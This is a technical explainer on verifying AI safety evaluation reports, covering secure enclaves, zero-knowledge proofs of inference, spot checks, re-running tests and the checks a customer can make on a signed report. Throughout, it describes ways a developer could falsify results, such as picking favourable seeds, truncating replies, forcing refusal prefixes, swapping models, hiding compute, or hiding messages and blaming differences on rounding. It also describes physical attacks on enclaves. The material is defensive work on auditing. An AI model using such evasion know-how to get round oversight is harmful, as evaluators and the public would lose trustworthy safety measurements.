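The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper gives this figure as 21.7, but that number compares the ordinary four-core processor with the GPU (2.61 / 0.12). The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that processor.

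Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor. The enclave cost more because the host computer also needs some cores, so the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large. They expect a version with a secure GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

A single test is affordable even at 48 times the GPU's cost. If Model M were this size and its 1,000 replies averaged 300 tokens each, the enclave would take about 45 hours and cost $17.40, while the GPU would take 25 minutes and cost 36 cents. The same multiple would be prohibitively expensive for the Inference protocol, which has to process every customer's prompts for as long as the model is on sale.

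The lower accuracy matters more to an evaluator than the price. The model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points below the 16-bit model on MMLU, mainly because it was quantised and could take in less text. A developer could fairly object that such a test understates its model's abilities. In a test for dangerous skills, that error would make the model look safer than it is.

The prototype also encrypts the secrets using an elliptic-curve key exchange. Someone who recorded the encrypted weights today could read them later if that method were broken. The paper allows for a post-quantum replacement, and a developer with valuable weights should insist on one.

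### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this approach on a leading developer's closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Trask and colleagues describe it in their technical report. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first, using prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts, which try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, provided the software.

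AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, on a machine with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

OpenMined's program, PySyft, organises such a test in seven steps.

1. The developer collects the weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator collects its prompts and test code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
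2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can turn the enclave off but gets no other special power.
3. Each side requests a hardware attestation.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the test to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its files and code, and may black out secret parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
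7. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved, and sends the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

The blacked-out code could copy the prompts and send them out, so Trask and colleagues limit what it can do. A model's code consists largely of standard mathematical operations from open-source libraries such as PyTorch, and an operation that adds two tables of numbers can't send anything over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the code can't leak the prompts, without learning how the model works.

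The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers itself, and its own staff assessed them. The hardware could therefore provide evidence of how the answers were produced, but not of whether AVERI judged them correctly.

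The paper admits three gaps in the protection:

- **Uninspected code.** Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check all of it against the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **Builds that outsiders can't reproduce.** Google publishes the source and the reference values for the operating system in the enclave, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy.
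- **Google's part in the check.** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps all require the evaluators to trust Google, which the enclave was supposed to shut out. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. That argument is much weaker here, because Google built the model, ran the cloud, supplied the operating system and checked the attestation. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, but *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) goes too far in stating that cryptography can verify that Google cannot see them.

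The gaps can be fixed. The talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* notes that users can run the checking service themselves. An evaluator could also ask for a different company's cloud.

The paper shows that the process works, but it gives neither scores nor the number of prompts, so it adds nothing to what the public knows about Gemini's safety. Its figure for the slowdown, under 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Google or OpenMined. Legal agreements and code review slowed the project down more than the hardware did, which may be the paper's most useful observation.

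OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier, more limited pilot in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Anthropic provided an open model, GPT-2 (released in 2019), as a stand-in for its own. The test set was five rows from a public collection of biology questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

The next obstacle is model size. The Gemini pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and would need at least 13 such GPUs. Each would have to prove its identity and encrypt its traffic with the others. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to such clusters.

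### Workflows among several parties

The Gemini pilot and *Attestable Audits* each needed its own protocol. A real audit may involve more parties, such as a developer, two evaluators who hide their prompts from each other, and a regulator who has to approve the test code. Designing a new chain of trust for every combination of parties would be slow and error-prone.

*Cove*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), offers a framework for building such audits from reusable parts. Each part is a computation with its own attestation, and the framework joins them into a workflow with several stages and parties. For Model M, one stage might certify the quantised copy, the next run the 1,000 prompts on it, and a third serve customers, with each stage relying on the attestation from the one before.

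The paper describes three uses in order of complexity: answering customers' prompts with proof of the model's test score, running a confidential benchmark, and having two parties verify each other's capabilities. The open-source version runs on Intel TDX and demonstrates the confidential benchmark from start to finish. It uses *Dstack* (2025), a framework for moving the same packaged software between different makers' enclaves, which would make it easier to repeat a test on a second maker's hardware.

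When several parties put code into one enclave, the attestation can list every program without showing how the programs may interact. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) makes this criticism of Cocos AI, a platform for joint machine learning. The Cocos AI manifest lists the datasets, programs and participants but sets no rules for how data moves between them, so one evaluator's code might read another's prompts. 2cVM is meant to let the parties verify such rules too. An evaluator joining a shared workflow of this kind should ask for the data-flow rules as well as the list of programs.

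### Whom the reader still has to trust

| Who or what | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Someone with its certifying keys signs attestations for software that never ran | A second run on another maker's chips |
| Cloud provider | Its staff tamper with the server | A provider with no stake in the result |
| Software in the enclave | A bug or hidden function leaks the prompts or changes the result | Open source, reproducible builds and as few programs as possible |
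| Whoever checks the attestation | It approves one that doesn't match | Both sides check for themselves |

Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the test on two makers' chips makes the result more reliable, because a reader needs to trust only one of the two. But it also puts the weights and prompts in two enclaves, and a flaw in either would leak them. An evaluator with public prompts and an open-weight model can run the test twice without this risk, while a developer with valuable weights may refuse. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both designed the secure hardware and ran the cloud, so the first two rows of the table both involve the same company.

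Researchers with physical access to servers have broken the guarantees of enclaves from the leading chip makers, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. Intel (2025) repeated that such attacks are outside the scope of its technology's protections. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations.

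Buyers may not know this. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Outside reviews can also leave out the enclave. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google service that processes users' data in enclaves, but did not review the part that runs on AMD's enclave technology.

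Chip makers don't defend enclaves against physical access, so the evidence for an evaluation report includes where the machine was kept and how it was physically secured. A developer that runs the enclave in its own data centre has that access, so the report should name the company that housed the machine.

When someone finds a flaw in a chip's firmware, readers should immediately stop trusting new attestations from the affected version. Older ones are harder to judge. An attacker has to act during a test to falsify its result, so a flaw that nobody knew about in March probably didn't affect a test run that month. But if the flaw exposes a chip's signing key, old attestations need an outside timestamp, as do reports signed with a stolen key.

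### The dispute over enclaves in AI governance

Gloria Z makes the fullest case for using enclaves to check that AI companies follow rules. Hardware can limit what a machine is able to do, so compliance depends less on people keeping promises. Enclaves also reduce the trade-off between safety and privacy. An auditor could confirm that every prompt passes through a safety filter without reading any prompts, because the attestation identifies the software that handles them. Zero-knowledge proofs could give stronger evidence, but they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

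Her most practical argument is that regulators could build on equipment that companies buy anyway, and benefit when those companies fix its flaws. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a company called Tinfoil already use or have published designs for enclaves that keep customers' AI conversations private. In these designs, the customer's app checks an attestation before it sends anything, which is much the same check that an auditor would make.

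Gloria Z also sets out the main objections. Whoever controls a chip maker's certifying keys can produce a valid attestation for any software, without having a chip. Outsiders can't inspect how the maker designs its chips or handles its keys. If two rival countries relied on enclaves to verify a treaty, the chips might all come from companies based in one of them, and each government would have physical access to its own data centres. She thinks most of the security flaws can be fixed and hopes for open chip designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, that anyone can examine, but she has no settled answer to the problem of the keys.

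Another objection is that an attestation covers only one enclave, not the rest of the data centre. The same machine could run a second, undeclared enclave. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, hiding 1% of the capacity would leave 10¹⁷ operations a second for secret work. After about 100 days, that would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit on training in a treaty that her institute has proposed. Similarly, a developer could run 27 private tests elsewhere and bring only the best variant to the enclave for the reported evaluation.

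*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that avoids chips both sides have to trust. Devices on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre would hash everything that passes. An auditor could later pick some of those hashes and demand the original data, which would go to a separate facility for checking.

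*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* defends random checks on the grounds that a cheat has to escape detection every time to stay hidden. The essay concedes that a failed check doesn't show what caused the failure. A hash might not match because someone cheated, because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or because the checking software misjudged an unusual case.

How much these objections matter depends on who might cheat and what they would gain. A government that wants to train a forbidden model in secret might spend years and billions of dollars on defeating a chip. A developer that wants a violation rate of 2.5% instead of 3.7% has much easier options, such as an unmeasured system prompt or a few extra private runs. For an ordinary evaluation report, a current enclave in a neutral company's data centre would be much better than relying on the developer's word, and the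 evaluator would do better to focus on checking that the measurement covers every setting. Enclaves shouldn't be the only safeguard for a treaty between rivals, though, because the objections about keys and physical access are serious in that case.

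## Showing it without special hardware: zero-knowledge proofs and re-running

A reader who accepts a result from an enclave has to trust the chip maker and anyone who could access the machine. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust either. The developer runs Model M on the 1,000 prompts and then proves that the committed weights produced the replies. The reader checks the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. The older alternative is for a second party to rerun the test. Re-running requires access to the model, and proofs take far more computing than the test itself, so researchers have also developed methods that use less computing by checking part of the computation or accepting an approximate match.

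### What the developer proves

Let C be the published commitment to the weights W, and let xᵢ and yᵢ be prompt i and its reply. The developer proves that it knows weights W for which all of the following hold:

- W matches C.
- yᵢ = F(W, xᵢ, rᵢ) for every prompt, where F is the model's exact computation and rᵢ is a seed that fixes any random choices.
- The score follows from the replies under the agreed scoring rule.

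If the replies are public, readers can calculate the score themselves and need no proof of that part.

The developer must not choose the seeds alone. If Model M gives forbidden help on a prompt half the time, the developer could try a few seeds, keep one that leads to a refusal, and produce a valid proof. The evaluator can prevent this by supplying a random number that goes into each seed.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that P × Q = S, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying P by Q in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The reader can instead pick a random column of numbers v and compare P × (Q × v) with S × v, which takes three million. If the reader works modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong S has at most about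 a one in two billion chance of passing. Modern proof systems combine many similar checks and leave most of the work to the prover. They derive the random numbers from a hash of the prover's commitments, so the reader doesn't have to take part in producing the proof, and they mask the intermediate values to hide the weights.

One clear disadvantage of zero-knowledge proofs compared with enclaves is that the evaluator cannot hide the prompts from the developer, who needs them to make the proof.

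### The 2024 design

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presented the first full design for proving test results on any standard type of model. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the prover. The design has four steps.

1. Setup: software converts the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that hold only if the model ran correctly. This produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
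2. Witness: the developer runs the test in the normal way and saves the data that each proof needs, including the input, the output and the hash of the weights.
3. Proof: for each input, the developer uses the proving key and the secret weights to make a proof. It reveals the output and the hash of the weights, but not the weights.
4. Aggregation: the developer packages the proofs into one claim about the model's score.

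South and colleagues describe three ways to package the proofs. The one that takes the least computation is to put them all in one file. This exposes the model's outputs, so readers can compute the score or look for problems that the developer didn't report, but a competitor could use the outputs to train a copycat model. The second is a larger proof that checks all the others and combines their outputs. It takes more computation and still exposes the outputs, so it makes sense mainly for posting results to a blockchain. The most private option is a custom proof that reveals only the final score. However, it also hides uneven performance, such as a face-recognition system that does well on average but badly on darker faces, and someone has to audit the code that calculates the score.

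The provider can return an answer at once and deliver the proof seconds, minutes or longer afterwards, a strategy the paper calls "predict, then prove". A customer who doubts an answer can also challenge the provider to prove that it came from the model with the published score. The provider fails the challenge if it cannot produce a proof with the same hash.

The researchers tested the design on very small models.

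| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 715 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older kind of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small modern language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

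Each nanoGPT output is a single token. If Model M had been that small and its 1,000 replies had averaged 300 tokens each, proving the test would have taken one machine about 26 years. The proofs can run in parallel, but nanoGPT is more than a million times smaller than today's largest commercial models. South and colleagues acknowledged that their system was extremely slow and not yet usable for leading models.

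### FlashProve

Proving speeds improved quickly. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, could prove outputs from models with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes, according to Solberg's *Sable* (2026). In August 2026 the company Attestable launched a commercial service limited to about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype built with researchers from several universities and companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents provable inference as a way to catch a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker who tampers with replies. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, not on its own Claude models.

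The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The developer can then prove requests in batches after the model has answered them. Maverick activates only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the prover works only on those. It also streams the weights from about 290 gigabytes of the computer's main memory, so one H100 GPU is enough. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the speed as 17 tokens a second for single requests and 111 for batches of 24.

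Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). An earlier open-source system, VerInf, needed 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores to check a proof for the same model, though its task and hardware were different. That comparison comes from 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's technical report.

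Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. The comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input, as 凤凰网 explains. Generating a token usually takes more GPU time than reading one, so the multiple for a whole request should be lower.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the first token of the reply. That token might be "I", which could begin either a refusal or a recipe, so an evaluator would need the option that checks every token in a stored reply. In Anthropic's tests, this option added no measurable time.

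### What it would cost to prove the 1,000 prompts

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate for the running example, assuming that Model M has the same size and design as Maverick, that each prompt and its reply together fit within 1,024 tokens, and that an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

- **Proving:** 1,000 prompts make 42 batches of up to 24. At 223 seconds a batch, this takes about 2.6 hours and costs about $8.
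- **Storage:** the proofs take up about 19 gigabytes.
- **Checking:** a computer with 24 threads could check 24 proofs at a time and finish in about 15 minutes, provided that the checks don't slow each other down.

A company would need dozens of times more GPUs to prove every answer it gives to customers, so expense is a strong argument against using proofs for all of a model's traffic. It is a weak argument against using them for evaluation reports, because the computing needed to prove a single evaluation has a trivial cost, far less than that of the engineers' time.

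The limits on what FlashProve can prove are a bigger obstacle than the price. In the running example, the evaluator sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and its window holds only 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. The evaluator would have to repeat the test with shorter replies and greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The safeguards also blocked 212 of the 1,000 requests, and a proof about Model M's weights would not cover those.

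Solberg points out that FlashProve's check of whole replies is looser than a check for the highest-scoring token, and that a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply. In a refusal test, a developer could exploit this by cutting off a reply just before the forbidden part. The evaluator should therefore count any reply that stops mid-sentence as incomplete, not harmless.

### The version that the proof covers

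Proof systems such as FlashProve work with whole numbers, but companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step. FlashProve therefore proves the output of an integer copy of the model. The copy's most likely next token differs from that of the 16-bit floating-point model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. In one of Anthropic's examples, the floating-point model gives a boiling time of seven minutes and the integer copy gives eight.

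Small differences add up over a reply, because each token influences the ones that follow. If 6.8% of tokens differed independently, the two versions would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of writing the same 300-token reply. Their overall violation rates could still be similar. Solberg found that integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a mathematics test and within 1.6 points on a test of general knowledge. A gap of that size would be serious when the violation rate is only 3.7%, so the evaluator should measure the rate for both versions.

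Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a complete reply, including when the model stopped and how it sampled each token from an agreed seed. It can handle up to 16,384 tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, one GPU can prove a 4,096-token request in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Proving 1,000 such requests one at a time would take about 26 hours and cost $64. Sable could therefore prove the example with its original temperature and reply length, at least for a model of this size.

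However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 20,000 of them could recover the weights, so twenty runs of the 1,000-prompt test would produce enough proofs to expose a closed model's weights. The proofs are also about seven times as large as FlashProve's. Sable suits evaluators of open-weight models, who want to show readers who lack a large GPU that the published transcripts are genuine.

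Readers also have to trust the verifier, the software that checks the proof. FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements, apart from a negligible chance of error. But it doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the code that people run all describe the same protocol. A mistake in the prover's code could leak the developer's weights, but it is less dangerous to readers than a mistake in the verifier, because a correct verifier would still reject a false proof. Cautious readers can run FlashProve's second verifier, which is written in Lean. It is slower than the first, but the two agreed on every test proof.

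### Checking a random part

A faster approach is to prove only some steps of the computation, chosen at random. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider records every intermediate value of a run and commits to the whole record with a Merkle tree. The checker then picks random paths through the computation, and the provider opens the values along them. Because of the commitment, the provider can't alter values after learning which ones will be checked. In tests on Llama-2-7B and the image classifier ResNet-18, the method took far less time than full proofs, which can need hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

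The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the computation it affects. If a fraction f of the paths contains an error, checking k random paths will find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Substituting another model changes nearly every path, so checking a few is enough. If the error affects only 1% of paths, the checker needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding it.

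*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs. Despite its name, the system is separate from Anthropic's. The provider serves the model in floating point as usual and records what it computed. It later proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct within the normal rounding error, and that randomly chosen tokens follow the sampling rule. In calibration runs on five models, the system wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of the main type. The largest model for which Song reports a full timing has only 0.6 billion parameters, and each proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

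The number of samples depends on how much cheating the reader will tolerate. Song aims for a chance of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, that a provider gets away with cheating above the threshold, even if it tries 2⁶⁴ times.

| Share of cheating that the check is designed to catch | Samples needed | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1× |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95× |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1× |
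| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6× |

The 315 samples form three groups of 105. If half the blocks are bad, the chance that 105 random ones all look good is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Multiplying by 2⁶⁴ attempts gives 2⁻⁴¹, which narrowly meets the target.

Song's default threshold of 50% is reasonable for catching a provider that saves money by serving a smaller model, because that affects the whole answer, but it is a poor fit for safety tests. Suppose Model M is about to give forbidden help, and the developer forces the first six tokens to read "I can't help with that". The model will probably continue refusing, and every later token can follow the sampling rule. In a reply of 100 tokens, only 6% break the rule, so even the 10% setting offers no guarantee of catching the change. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system does not protect against. Refusals tend to be short, so an evaluator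 can avoid this problem by having the provider prove every token.

### Running the test again

A second evaluator can also repeat the test. For an open-weight model, this requires the weights, prompts, code, settings, grader and suitable hardware. For a closed model, the second evaluator usually has only the API, and the model behind it may have changed since March.

Even with identical weights, a repeated run may give different text. One reason is random sampling, which the evaluator can control by recording the seeds. Another is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are processing. A tiny difference in the result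 can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the replies diverge from there.

Auditors therefore often accept approximate matches, but Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that a provider could then hide messages in the output, alter the software or add undeclared work to a batch, and blame the differences on rounding. Cankaya finds that common inference software is deterministic, so it produces the same bits each time under the same conditions, but that the bits change when the conditions do. An evaluator who wants others to reproduce the transcripts exactly should therefore record the GPU type, the software versions and the make-up of each batch as well as the seeds.

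If exact matching isn't possible, the second evaluator can compare only the violation rates, which is a much weaker check. Suppose the developer invents a result of 25 violations in 1,000 prompts, or 2.5%, when the true rate is 3.7%. A second evaluator who runs 1,000 prompts once each has only about a 28% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Running each prompt ten times raises that chance to about 80%.

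Activation fingerprints make re-running more precise. A method called TOPLOC stores a compact hash of some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, with each answer. A checker who has the weights recomputes the activations and tests whether they are close enough to the originals. Its developers reported no false alarms or missed substitutions in their experiments. They also reported that checks ran up to 100 times faster than the original inference, because the checker processes the finished text all at once instead of writing it token by token. The experiments are good evidence that fingerprints catch common substitutions, but weaker evidence that they would catch a developer who knows the method and designs a cheat to stay within its tolerance. Song also notes that the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the sampling seed, which customers of a closed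 model never have.

Two parties who both have the weights can settle a disagreement about a result without a third party repeating the whole run. In refereed delegation, each party commits to its intermediate results, and a referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until one step remains. The referee then recomputes only that step. Narrowing a million steps to one takes at most 20 rounds. The method requires a deterministic computation and at least one honest party.

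An evaluator could also publish everything needed to re-run the test. This is most useful for open-weight models, because anyone with the hardware can then expose a false result. For a closed model, the developer could recognise the published prompts in its API traffic and send them to a more cautious model. Developers could also train on the prompts, and some prompts may be dangerous to publish. The evaluator could therefore reveal only a random part of the committed set.

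### From the tested model to the one on sale

Proofs can also connect an evaluation report to the model that customers use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, and describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proofs would also help developers notice if an insider or intruder had tampered with a model in use.

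The evaluator would put the commitment to the weights in the signed report. The developer would sign every answer, and customers would challenge a random selection. The developer would then use the same commitment to prove the challenged answers. If the developer secretly served a cheaper model for 1% of requests, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching it. With FlashProve, one GPU would take about 48 minutes to produce 300 proofs. The developer must not know in advance which answers customers will challenge, or it could use the evaluated model for only those requests.

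An honest provider could still fail a challenge if it serves a floating-point model but its proofs cover an integer version. It could avoid this by serving the integer version, as Solberg proposes, and accepting a small loss of quality. A provider that doesn't want to do this could use tolerant checks such as Song's, but these leave gaps.

Like an enclave's measurement, the commitment has to cover the system prompt and safeguards. Song's commitment includes the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, but the first version excludes content from other models, such as outside safety classifiers. The developer would need a separate commitment for each of those models.

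Proofs don't reveal unreported runs either, so the commitment should still go into a public log before the test begins.

### Agents and graders

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest results to prove, because a single token can contain the whole answer and anyone can compare it with the key. Coding tests are harder. South and colleagues explain that to prove a score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, without revealing the model's code, a developer would have to prove every token in the right order and then prove what happened when the code ran.

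Tests of AI agents can produce long records. In a hacking test, a model may take a hundred steps and build up a record of more than 100,000 tokens. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove 16,384 tokens, and about half of the work at that length goes into attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. The work for attention grows with the square of the length, while the rest grows in proportion to it. If those trends continued and the system could handle 131,072 tokens, proving one run of a 32-billion-parameter model would take about four hours. A test with 200 such runs would take one GPU about a month. Spot checks make more sense at this scale, especially if the evaluator adds full proofs for the steps that decided the outcome.

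Agents also act on information from outside the model. If a command-line tool reports that an attack succeeded, a proof can show how the model responded to that message, but not that the attack worked. Song's system doesn't prove that tool outputs are true either. The evaluator should therefore run the tools on its own machines and sign their outputs, or run the tools in an enclave.

Model-based graders require a second set of proofs. To prove that Model G marked 37 of the 1,000 replies as violations, someone has to commit to Model G's weights and prove 1,000 more outputs. Each grading input contains the grading instructions, the original prompt and the whole reply, so it may not fit into FlashProve's 1,024 tokens even if the original exchange did. An evaluator can avoid most of this work by choosing an open-weight grader with greedy decoding, because readers who have the transcripts can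 then run it themselves. If the transcripts are secret, the grader could run in an enclave. Either way, readers learn only that Model G gave those verdicts, and a person still has to read a sample of the replies to estimate how often it was wrong.

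## Checking a signed report and finding what it leaves to trust

Suppose a customer is choosing a model in June and receives the report on Model M, which records 37 violations in 1,000 prompts from a test run in an enclave on 3 March. The report comes with the evaluator's credential, a log receipt and a hardware attestation. Software can do most of the first six checks below in seconds, or in about 15 minutes if the report comes with zero-knowledge proofs instead of an attestation, but a person has to do the last two.

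### Eight checks

1. Resolve the signer. The software looks up the evaluator's DID and gets its public keys. If the look-up fails, the evaluator's website may be down, its domain may have lapsed, or it may have deleted an old key. An unfamiliar DID that resolves perfectly is more worrying than a familiar one that fails today.
2. Check the credential and its status. A pass shows that the accreditation body vouched for this DID, for refusal testing, on 3 March. A revoked credential may mean misconduct, but the evaluator may also have closed its testing department or stopped paying its fees. The customer has to ask the accreditation body which it was, and when.
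3. Verify the signature. If it passes, nobody has changed the file since someone signed it with the evaluator's key. If it fails, someone may have edited the 37, or an email program may have changed the line endings. Comparing the file with a fresh copy from the evaluator usually settles the matter.
4. Check the log entry. A valid receipt shows that the report existed by the logged time. The customer should also confirm that the evaluator registered the test before running it, and look for other registered runs of Model M that have no result. A missing receipt can point to a backdated report, or to an evaluator that used a different log.
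5. Compare the commitments. The hash of the weights should match the model on sale, and the root of the prompts should match the one registered before the test. A different model hash may mean that the developer swapped the model. It may also mean that the developer released an announced update, or that two tools hashed the same files differently.
6. Check the hardware attestation or proof. An attestation shows that a genuine chip measured the agreed software, and a proof shows that the committed weights produced the replies. An attestation can fail because a different program ran, or because the customer's list of reference values is older than the machine's firmware.
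7. Open a random sample of transcripts. Each one should match the signed root, and its verdict should fit the reply. A mismatch may come from tampering or from a damaged file.
8. Read the scope. The customer compares the tested system prompt, safeguards, language and date with the intended use. A report on English prompts is poor evidence about a product for Polish teenagers, even if it passes every other check.

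In ordinary software, a failed signature check usually comes from a badly managed key. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) examined signatures from 2023 in PyPI and its Java counterpart, Maven Central. On PyPI, they could not find the public key for 23.4% of signatures, and the signer had revoked the key for another 18.5%. On Maven Central, the most common fault was an expired key, at 15.0%. Only 0.2% of signatures on Maven Central, and almost none on PyPI, were themselves wrong, for example because they belonged to another file. Checking software should show which fault it found, because an expired key can be raised with the evaluator by email, while a changed file is a reason not to use the report.

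Checks can also be too strict. pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that this rule blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages. One genuine security fix, which a maintainer published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures. pnpm flagged it as a "possible package takeover", and 994 public projects now exempt that release from the rule.

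Santos-Grueiro also tested a rule that raises an alert whenever any part of the signer's certified identity changes. It raised alerts for 75.8% of the packages with at least two releases signed with short-lived certificates, mainly because certificates name the branch or version of the code, which changes in normal work. A customer's software should therefore compare the evaluator's DID, not every field in a certificate.

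Comparing model hashes may cause even more false alarms, because many people run quantised copies. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild its files exactly, and all omitted the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings. When Liu and Tsai tested four of the collections more closely, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After adding a compiler setting and some missing details of the quantisation, they could rebuild seven of eight files bit for bit.

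When Liu and Tsai rebuilt one small model honestly with different compiler settings, about 0.2% of its weights changed, mostly by tiny amounts. They also made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", using edits too small for any of their statistical tests to catch. Accepting a near match is therefore unsafe, and the customer needs the hash of the exact copy that the developer serves.

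### How many transcripts to open

Suppose someone altered 50 of the 1,000 transcripts. Each transcript that the customer opens at random has a 95% chance of being intact. The chance that 59 of them are all intact is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so a customer who opens 59 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered transcript.

This slightly understates the customer's chances, because nobody opens the same transcript twice. The exact formula, which Liu and Tsai use for checking parts of a model, is

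P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where N is the number of transcripts, m the number altered, k the number opened, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 1,000, m = 50 and k = 59, P is 95.6%. For a set of this size 57 would be enough, but 59 works for a set of any size.

The customer needs a much larger sample when fewer transcripts have been altered. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered transcript, the customer would have to open 258 if 10 were altered and 950 if only one was. A cheat may need to alter only a few. Altering nine transcripts would turn 46 violations into 37, and a sample of 59 would include at least one of those nine only 42% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of 282.

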